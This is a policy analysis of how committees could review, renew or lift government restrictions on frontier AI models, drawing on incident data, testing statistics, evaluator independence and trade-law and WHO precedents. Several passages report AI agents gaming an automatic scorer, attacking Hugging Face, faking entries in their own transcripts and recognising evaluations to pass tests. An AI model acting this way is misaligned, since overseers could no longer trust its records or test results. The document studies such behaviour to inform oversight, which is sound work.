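Incidents are real events, but people count them in different ways. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models. It reports that in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI declared one security incident. A regulator could truthfully record 1, 10 or 19 incidents in its annual statistics.

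Public incident databases add another difficulty because they depend on news coverage. The OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an international incident monitor, classes the launch of Astra as an incident or hazard. On this measure, a model that gets a lot of coverage will seem more dangerous than an equally capable one that gets little. A company that looks hard for misconduct and publishes what it finds will also seem worse than one that doesn't look.

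If nobody can use a model, nobody can misuse it, so three months without an attack under a restriction would be just as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. Even on the open market, a quiet period would be little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A model that would lead to one serious attack every two years on average would get through any given three months without one about 88% of the time. A committee that had started with a 10% suspicion that the model was this dangerous could lower it only to about 9%.

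A fall in observed misbehaviour can even be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because OpenAI was evidently able to catch it. METR said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Incidents are more useful as material for new tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how AISI built 100 simulated scenarios from what it had seen in July to measure how often the behaviour occurred. A committee could use that rate far more easily than a count of one incident. But the method can find only variations on failures that have already happened, and AISI calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

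### Estimated probabilities of catastrophe

A committee could ask experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe if it lifts the restriction. Members could weigh this estimate of the danger itself directly against the benefits lost by waiting, but experts disagree widely about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The two groups hardly moved closer together, even though participants spent months exchanging arguments and were rewarded for persuading each other.

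Those forecasts covered all AI over most of a century. A review committee would need the probability for one model over the next few months, and no forecaster has a track record on that question.

Finke considers a treaty under which a council of experts would estimate the chance of catastrophe over a period such as 25 years, with and without the limits on AI. He doubts that governments would accept the estimate. One government might care most about mass unemployment and another about AI systems that escape control, and governments might collectively be more or less cautious than their experts. A single percentage would hide these differences, and governments would face them again when they had to act on it.

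### One test and two decisions

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of these disagreements. Suppose the committee in the water-utility case thinks there is a 10% chance that the model, with its new filter, is dangerous, meaning that restoring customers' access to it would lead to a serious attack. The advisers have a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones.

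Imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80 of the dangerous ones and misses 20. It clears 810 of the 900 safe ones and wrongly flags 90. So 830 models pass, 20 of them dangerous, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%.

Now suppose that dangerous models can often recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so that the test catches only 40% of them. Of the 870 models that pass, 60 would be dangerous, so a model that passes would have a 6.9% chance of being dangerous. The company would show the committee the same certificate in both cases.

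This worry is realistic. OpenAI's system card, in the passages thezvi quotes, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The catch rate is also hard to measure, because researchers would need models they already knew to be dangerous. They can instead train models to hide an ability and see whether testers notice. AISI tried ten detection methods this way in 2025, but a model trained to hide an ability for an exercise may not hide it the way a dangerous model would.

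Keeping the model off until the next review would cost $0.5 billion, so the committee should lift the restriction if the expected harm, the probability of danger multiplied by the damage, is less than that. If a serious attack would do $10 billion of damage, the probability would have to be below 5%, and if it would do $1 trillion of damage, below 0.05%.

| Result | Chance of danger | If the harm is $10 billion | If the harm is $1 trillion |
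|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, with an 80% catch rate | 2.4% | Lift | Keep |
| Pass, with a 40% catch rate | 6.9% | Keep | Keep |

Two members could therefore agree on the test, its catch rate and the 2.4%, and still vote on opposite sides. One is thinking of a series of expensive break-ins, and the other of a collapse of the power grid or the payments system. Both understand the evidence, but their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of 100, and they can't find out which is right by testing the model again.

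More tests might still lead the two members to agree. If the model passed four independent tests of the better kind, the chance that it is dangerous would fall to about 0.03%, low enough for both of them. A safe model would fail at least one of the four about a third of the time, so the committee would also need a way to deal with false alarms. The larger problem is that the tests may not be independent. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise the rest, in which case the last three passes would add almost no evidence. The more cautious member should say what evidence would be enough to lift the restriction, because otherwise it has become a permanent ban that nobody proposed.

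### The case for a fixed threshold anyway

A fair objection is that officials can do as they like if every number is debatable. Even a crude fixed threshold prevents this. Before spending billions on training, a company can find out whether it will face a restriction. Neither a minister who dislikes the company nor the company's lobbyists can change the threshold for it. Competitors with the same result get the same treatment, and a court can check whether officials followed the rule. Without a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 came back because of test results or because of Anthropic's other commitments.

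The idea also has political support. The day before AISI published the Zero Energy results, the British prime minister said it was time to draw a clear line so that people keep control over AI, according to TRT Haber.

These advantages probably outweigh the faults when a metric is used only to start a review. The EU's short-selling rule uses one this way. When a share's price falls by 10%, the regulator must consider a ban but doesn't have to impose one. An AI rule could similarly require a review whenever a model passed a named hacking test, provided the rule also specified the harness, the budget, which safeguards were on and how to score cheating. If the threshold were too low, the committee would hold some unnecessary meetings.

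A fixed number is much riskier for lifting a restriction, because companies will work to satisfy it and a mistake makes the model available to everyone again. It could also prove too strict. Once every leading model scores above the line on the hacking test, a rule banning such models would require the government to switch them all off. The government would more likely ignore the rule, which would remove the predictability that justified it.

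### Judging without a single number

A committee could read several indicators together, such as how often skilled attackers get past the filter, what they gain when they do, how often the model exceeds its instructions, and how quickly the company notices. METR did something like this when its time horizon failed and it turned to other scores and the long-term trend. A model or a company can game one indicator more easily than several, though a model that recognises tests could distort most of them at once. Using several indicators also gives each side more to choose from, as India's four tests of reserves did, so the committee should fix the list before the results arrive.

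Structured expert judgement is a way to get estimates from specialists without letting the most senior or talkative one decide. The organiser asks a narrow question, such as how many of 1,000 skilled attempts will get past the new filter in its first month. Each expert privately writes down a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The experts then see one another's ranges and reasons, without names, and may revise their own.

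The organiser can also ask the experts questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. If one expert's ranges contain the truth nine times out of ten and another's only five times, the first expert's estimates should count for more. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of weighting experts this way, which engineers have used for nuclear safety and scientists for volcanoes. It should work fairly well for filters, where answers arrive within weeks. It can't show who is good at predicting a $1 trillion catastrophe, because nobody's predictions of one have been tested.

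The most promising alternative is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI has worked on safety cases since 2024. In the water-utility case, the company might argue that its filter stops the reported technique and close variations on it, that the few attackers who get through gain little they couldn't get from rival products, and that its staff can detect and cut off an attacker within an hour. The company would give test results for each claim and state what would prove it wrong.

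The committee could then challenge the weakest claim. If rival products are far less useful to attackers, the second claim fails, and members can ask whether the other two are strong enough without it. The company also has to state in its safety case which version of the model it covers and who will use it, so it can't quietly use tests of one version to defend another.

The argument that a model is safe has to change as models improve. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system cannot carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI could still make part of that argument for GPT-5.6, which failed against well-defended targets. For Astra, OpenAI has to argue that the safeguards will work. This is harder because each new technique for bypassing them puts that claim in doubt again.

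A safety case doesn't establish how safe is safe enough, so the members who disagreed about $10 billion and $1 trillion would still have to vote. Its reliability also depends on the honesty of the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and that those responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A company that wants its model back in use has an even stronger reason to assume the model is safe, so the committee should also hear from people who have tried to prove the company wrong.

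## What outside technical advisers can settle

People who have tried to break a company's safeguards can tell a committee a lot about how well those safeguards work, but not whether to restore the model. Suppose advisers in the water-utility case make 300 independent attempts to get past the new filter, and all of them fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded on average, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time. The advisers can therefore say with 95% confidence that attempts of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 straight failures.

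That is a factual finding that another team could check. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much damage an attack would do and how much danger the public should accept. Advisers can help estimate the damage, but an engineer who has measured the filter has no better claim than the people who drink the utility's water to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Some questions, such as "Are the safeguards strong enough?", mix fact and judgement so thoroughly that experts answer both parts without noticing. Anthropic reported that government researchers had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but a committee can do little with that description unless it also knows how many attacks the testers tried and how many worked. Advisers also make judgements when they choose which attacks to try and when to stop. A committee can't remove these judgements, but it can agree on the question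 before testing starts and ask the advisers to write down what they left out.

Governments have had to impose restrictions based on incomplete science before, without a number like a country's reserves to guide them. Trade law on food and plant health provides for such restrictions, and American virologists have worked under one.

### Provisional bans on food and crops

The WTO's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Under it, each government decides how much risk to tolerate, and may choose to tolerate none, but it must normally base its measures on an assessment of the risk by scientists.

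Article 5.7 makes an exception for a government that has to act before the science is ready. The WTO's Appellate Body set out four conditions in 1999, and a government must meet all of them:

- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases its measure on the pertinent information it does have;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment;
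- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

That case concerned Japan, which required exporters to prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and some other crops that their treatment killed codling moth, a pest. Japan lost because it had not looked for evidence on whether the varieties differed and had not reviewed its rule in about four years, although the evidence was fairly easy to get. The reasonable time for a review depends partly on how hard the evidence is to get, so a ministry that can have a filter tested in two weeks could hardly justify taking a year.

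In a 2003 dispute about American apples and fire blight, a plant disease that people had studied for some 200 years, the Appellate Body held that the first condition requires evidence too thin for an adequate risk assessment. Uncertainty alone doesn't satisfy it. An AI ministry could easily meet the condition on the evening of an attack. After a month of testing, it would have to explain why an adequate assessment was still impossible, and disagreement among experts would not be a sufficient reason.

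The best-known ruling in this area concerned genetically modified crops. In June 1999 several EU countries declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had better rules on labelling and tracing. The EU never formally adopted a ban, but approvals stopped. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium that caused undue delay. The EU had argued that the science was complex and still developing. The panel answered that regulators in that position could refuse a crop, approve it with conditions or restrict it provisionally, but still had to reach a decision.

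The panel regarded the moratorium as a way of running the approval procedure, so it did not test it under Article 5.7. It applied the article to nine bans that six EU countries had placed on crops the EU had already approved. The EU's scientific committees had assessed those crops and kept to their conclusions after reviewing the six countries' objections. This showed that there was enough evidence for an assessment, so the bans failed. The panel gave no opinion on whether modified crops are safe.

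Many European governments still didn't want genetically modified crops. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that a country could refuse to grow them for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming to have found a new danger. More than half the member states did so within months. Their scientific advisers had settled what they could, and the governments now had to admit that they disagreed about something else. A minister who wants to keep an AI model off for reasons of trade or foreign policy should also have to admit it.

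### The pause on risky virus research

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. These gain-of-function experiments can show which mutations to watch for in nature, but an accident with an altered virus could start a pandemic. That summer, American government laboratories had disclosed several safety failures, including one involving anthrax. The pause affected 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten.

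The government then followed roughly the process this reference has imagined for AI. A standing group of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, drew up the requirements for a study of risks and benefits. A consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, carried out the study and delivered about 1,000 pages. Gryphon had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, because nobody had kept good records, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones that laboratories already handled. An AI adviser can likewise compare a product with its rivals.

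In May 2016 the board advised that only a small subset of these experiments needed extra oversight, and that some should not go ahead if their benefits could not justify their risks. The board gave principles for judging the experiments but no numerical limit. The government lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing individual projects.

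The pause lasted 38 months, and the advisers had finished about halfway through. Officials spent the rest on the White House's guidance, issued in January 2017, days before a change of president, and on the department's own procedure, which took another eleven months. Faster scientific advice would have shortened only the first half, and officials had no expiry date to meet in the second.

The advisers were also less independent of the decision than they appear. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the paused research, commissioned Gryphon's study, provided the board's staff and announced the end of the pause. The scope of the new procedure also remained unclear. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for giving no standard for when an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more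 dangerous virus.

A similar restriction returned on 5 May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House science office had written a new policy. The office had 120 days to write it, but the deadline passed in September without a policy, so the research stayed on hold. A deadline for the officials who write the rules does little for the people under a restriction if those officials face no consequences for missing it.

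### Who could advise on AI

AISI, which the British government funds, is probably the most experienced public tester of frontier models. But it can test unreleased models only if their makers agree and their makers' government doesn't block access. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving AISI early access. A committee that relied on AISI alone could have lost its adviser because of a decision in Washington.

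AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also depends on voluntary agreements with developers and largely looks at national security risks (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Because the center is part of the Commerce Department, it would be an awkward adviser on the department's own orders.

The EU's scientific panel, which can send alerts to the AI Office, has a firmer legal basis. It has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. They must publish their interests and keep what they learn confidential. The AI Office doesn't have to act on their alerts.

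The UN's scientific panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that must not prescribe policy. The panel has no right to inspect models. Before the UN settled the panel's design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended a core committee of experts without ties to industry or government, working with a separate council of companies. Under the proposal, governments could add dissenting footnotes but could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote. A review committee could borrow that rule to stop members from quietly rewriting unwelcome findings.

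About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed another body on 13 October 2026. It would set standards for containing advanced models that can hack, and keep a registry of serious incidents, eventually a public one. As Reuters describes it, advisers could test a company against the body's standards instead of inventing one in each emergency. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, containment standards would be more useful than he seems to think, because engineers are good at meeting standards.

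California has begun to build a market for private AI auditing. According to Random Length News, two laws signed in September provide a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a similar U.S. House bill under which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

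The newest arrangement puts evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic announced in September that it would bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. If that is the run OpenAI restarted on 28 August, METR's assessment began too late to inform the restart.

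Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluators exist yet, that they can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

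| Adviser | Mandate | Access | Who pays | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests advanced models for the government | Companies' consent; the US government can interfere | British government | Publishes its own reports |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models, largely for national security risks | Voluntary agreements | US government | Publishes some evaluations |
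| EU scientific panel | Advises the AI Office and sends it alerts | Through demands the Commission makes for it | EU | Bound by confidentiality |
| UN scientific panel | Annual assessment of AI research | No right to inspect models | United Nations | Public annual report |
| METR | Evaluates models and investigates incidents | Whatever each company agrees to | Donors; companies give free computing | Publishes after companies' redactions |
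| California's verification organisations | Check models against safety standards | By contract with the company | The company, unless the state changes this | Depends on state standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Agreed topics inside one company | Selected models, data and staff | Anthropic pays Accenture; some nonprofits plan to use their own funds | At OpenAI, after a disclosure period |
| Body proposed by 400 scientists | Containment standards and an incident registry | For governments to settle | For governments to settle | Registry eventually public |

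None of these advisers combines a legal right to examine a model, independence from both the company and the ministry, and a right to publish. The EU panel comes closest on access, and AISI on publication.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives the most detailed account so far of what an outside adviser can learn after an incident. METR published it on 26 August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of a message board the agents had improvised. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

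They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They set out to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to fake entries in their own records, so a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. METR found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

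An outsider would have had great difficulty guessing any of this from OpenAI's public statements. The report also came close to being less thorough. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and for the first two visits the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR described the gaps this left, OpenAI invited it back and supplied every transcript it could find that mentioned the message board.

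To check whether they had been given enough, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their collection for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Any adviser who depends on a company's documents could use this method to estimate how much is missing without relying on the company's word.

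#### What METR could not check

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would help. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, which ended on 13 July, although it has said that agents compromised its own systems after that date. The investigators could not query the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

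Most transcripts were also extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. Sol made errors they didn't catch for some time, and its analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. As a partial protection, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any undisclosed redactions that were important to METR's conclusions. METR stated that it had not.

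The findings could have helped a committee judge whether OpenAI was right to stop its agents in July. They would have been little help in deciding whether to let the agents restart, because that required information about the safeguards and repairs. METR had earlier described what a full investigation should cover, including whether a developer's countermeasures would address the causes, and acknowledged that one could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. The narrower investigation was worth having quickly, but a company that sets the scope can allow close scrutiny of what happened while keeping the decision about what to do next entirely to itself.

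### Soft pressure

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, according to CalMatters. In its own report, METR wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stood by its conclusions. The admission was honest, and most auditors under the same pressure probably wouldn't make it.

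METR depends on OpenAI for access rather than payment. It took no money for the investigation, only about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on California's auditor laws, described hearing evaluators say "we want them to let us back in" and wondered what they were leaving unsaid.

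Companies can also weaken an evaluation by giving it too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. The order against Fable 5 lasted only about 12 working days, so a 20-day evaluation that started on the first day would not have finished before the order ended. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers also often share one connection to a model and soon reach its usage limit.

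Outside advisers may also rely on people inside the company to speak candidly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the three, advisers will find fewer engineers willing to be candid with them.

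An adviser's personal and political ties can also prompt objections. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a building with staff of AI companies, and that some of those involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. The same adviser could face objections from a ministry for being too close to the laboratories and from a laboratory for being too worried about AI.

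#### Letting someone else choose the auditor

The experts who advised California in November proposed that the state license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or competence. CalMatters reports that they also asked the state to consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies could no longer hire their own. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the present system to bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants governments and companies to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

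*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests such changes work. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

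The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved. The repeat measurements probably mattered a good deal, and they are easier to do for smoke than for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Still, an AI regulator could ask a second team to repeat a sample of attacks on a filter, much as the Gujarat regulator had chimney readings repeated.

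State assignment would also create its own conflict of interest in an emergency. If the ministry that switched off the model in the water-utility case also picked the testers, they would have an incentive to please the ministry. The committee should choose the testers from a list drawn up before anyone knows which company or order they will examine.

The advisers should not include anyone whose earlier work is in dispute. In a 2008 case about European bans on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel had compromised its independence by consulting two experts who had taken part in the international safety assessments the EU was contesting. The same reasoning would exclude METR from advising on a training run it had approved as an embedded evaluator. It would also exclude the government testers who examined Fable 5's safeguards before its release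 from judging whether those tests were good enough.

### The laboratories' reply

Companies can answer that outsiders with no ties to the industry will not understand the systems they assess. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means their careers have overlapped with those of the people they assess. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organisations, counts a few dozen evaluation groups worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Hatheway, who is critical of the companies, writes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the laboratories and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

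The Hugging Face investigation supports this reply. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data. The company raised METR's usage limit tenfold and switched off filters that would have stopped Sol from reading about hacking. A court could have ordered OpenAI to hand over the transcripts, but it is hard to imagine an order securing that much practical help in a busy month. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it.

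A committee should look for advisers who know people at the laboratories, and should hire some who used to work there. Morse and colleagues sensibly propose excluding experts whom a company or government currently employs or pays substantially as consultants, but not former employees. They would hear from industry through its own council, because nobody else knows as much about what the models can do.

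The adviser needs the company's cooperation, but the company doesn't have to decide which questions the adviser may ask, how long the work lasts or which sentences the public may read. The IMF also needs its members' cooperation, but they don't choose which economists read their figures. A company has a legitimate claim to keep details that would help an attacker or a competitor out of the public version. It could show those details to the committee in confidence, so that the people voting on the restriction see what the adviser saw.

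## How a committee decides to renew, narrow or lift a restriction

Once the advisers have reported, the committee votes, and the result can depend on the voting rules. Suppose the committee in the water-utility case has 15 members, and on the day the order expires, 9 want to continue it and 6 want to end it. If renewal needs two thirds of the members, the 9 are one vote short and customers get the model back. If lifting the order needs two thirds, the 6 are four votes short and the model stays off.

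With a simple majority, the nine would win whichever default rule applied, and the default would matter only in a tie. Under consensus, every member has a veto, which is how India kept import quotas for four years after the IMF had found its reserves adequate.

### Who has to persuade whom

If renewing the order requires a two-thirds vote, the ministry has to persuade ten of the 15 members that the danger remains, and six unconvinced members can end the order. If lifting it requires two thirds, the burden shifts to the company to show ten members that the danger has passed, and six can keep the model off by asking for another test.

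The ministry has the easier claim to prove, because it needs only one working attack to show that a filter fails. Proving that the filter always works is harder, since no number of failed attacks rules out a successful one. If the ministry can't produce a working attack after a month of trying, its case is weak, and it seems fair to end the order.

The company controls the model, the records and the engineers. It gains by answering the advisers slowly if the order ends unless the ministry proves its case, and by answering quickly if the order stands until the company proves its own. Lifting the order too early may also do far more harm than keeping it too long, since a premature release might kill people, while an unnecessary month offline costs money.

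If a company is slow to answer, a committee can add a day to the order for every day the company withholds access. The order would still expire unless the committee renewed it. The committee could also let a simple majority renew the order the first time, when the advisers have had little time to test anything, and require two thirds after that. A vote of nine to six would then be enough for the first renewal but not the second. A company that wants to publish its model's weights should carry the burden of proof throughout, because nobody can take the weights back.

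### Who should vote

A committee of governments would have the authority to enforce its decisions, but its members might be too lenient with one another, which is also a risk on ESMA's board. Regulators know the law and often the product, but the regulator that issued the order shouldn't vote on it. Scientists can tell a good test from a bad one.

The restricted company and its rivals should speak but not vote. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer who has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a rival voting on whether to prolong one would have the same incentive. Customers can best describe how the shutdown hurts them, but the people who drink the utility's water never bought the model and need a representative on the committee just as much. One workable division of the 15 seats would be six regulators from outside the ministry, five scientists and four members who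 represent users and the wider public.

Members with a conflict of interest have to stand aside, and the rules must say how to count their empty seats. If six of the 15 members want to end the order and three of them stand aside, nine of the remaining twelve want to continue it. The order survives if the rule requires two thirds of those voting, but lapses if it requires two thirds of all 15 seats, which is ten votes. Depending on the rule, a company could therefore gain by having members whose votes it expects to lose anyway disqualified, or by keeping them in place. Appointing substitutes in advance removes most of this problem.

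Secret evidence is harder to handle. A ministry may learn of an attack from an informant but be unable to tell the company. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded side, but normally can't discuss the evidence with the person they represent. An advocate assisted by a good engineer could at least ask whether the reported attack works against the new filter. The committee should give no weight to evidence that the ministry won't show even to the committee's cleared members.

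The committee should then publish the vote, its finding on each condition, the reasons of members who disagreed and a note of anything it left out. A company that reads these reasons knows what to fix. Members also know that the next company will quote their reasons back to them.

### The WHO's committee

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, keeps the advice separate from the decision. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, the WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". If it is, he issues temporary recommendations on matters such as travel and trade. Before doing either, he asks for the views of an Emergency Committee, whose members he picks from a roster of experts.

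The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the rules as countries amended them in 2024. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by a country where the outbreak is occurring. That country may also present its views, but it can't delay the meeting to do so. It can later propose ending the emergency or the recommendations, and argue for this before the committee. The company with the new filter needs the same right, and the ministry would want the same ban on delaying the meeting.

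In July 2022, WHO's emergency committee split over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in dozens of countries. Six members favoured declaring an emergency and nine opposed it. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway, and WHO published the arguments on both sides. He could act without the committee's agreement, and responsibility for the decision was clearly his.

This works partly because governments may ignore the recommendations. Some countries wanted to delete the word "non-binding" from their definition, according to WHO's *Technical recommendations of the Review Committee regarding Amendments to the IHR* (2023), but the 2024 amendments kept it. An order to switch off a company's product, however, is binding immediately. If the minister who signed it also chose the advisers and could overrule them, the review would give the company only a second opinion.

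Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, by up to three months at a time. They may not continue beyond the second annual meeting of WHO's member states after he declares the emergency. The 2024 amendments, which took effect for the last group of countries on 19 September 2026 (WHO, 2024), kept both limits.

Practice has been looser than the text. WHO declared polio an emergency in May 2014 and was still renewing its recommendations more than ten years later. The review of mpox went better. The committee met for the third time about a new outbreak in February 2025. WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025) records that the Director-General accepted the committee's advice that the emergency continued, but issued revised recommendations. He ended that emergency in September.

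When a problem outlasts its emergency, WHO can also issue standing recommendations, on the advice of a different committee. According to ASIL Insights (2024), the regulations set no time limit for these, so the Director-General chose the end dates himself: 30 April 2025 for Covid-19 and 20 August 2024 for mpox. An AI committee could similarly hand a lasting problem to ordinary regulation, as happened with ESMA's reporting threshold.

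### Reviews that Congress didn't hold

For fifty years, the United States has tested whether an expiry date and a duty to review can keep emergencies temporary. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee set out to study a national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 and nobody had ended. It found that four national emergencies were still in force. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which introduced both measures.

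An emergency under the Act lasts one year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, but the president can renew it by publishing a notice. Every six months each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House that members were forcing themselves "to come to grips periodically" with emergencies.

The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to meet regularly to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but for decades it rarely did. The Congressional Research Service report *National Emergencies Act* (2025) found that a Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 and decided both times that no vote was warranted. It found no record of Congress or its committees meeting again to discuss ending any emergency until 2005. Congress seems to have read the duty to consider a vote as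 merely allowing one. The Iran emergency began in November 1979, and by early 2025 the Act had called for about 90 reviews of it.

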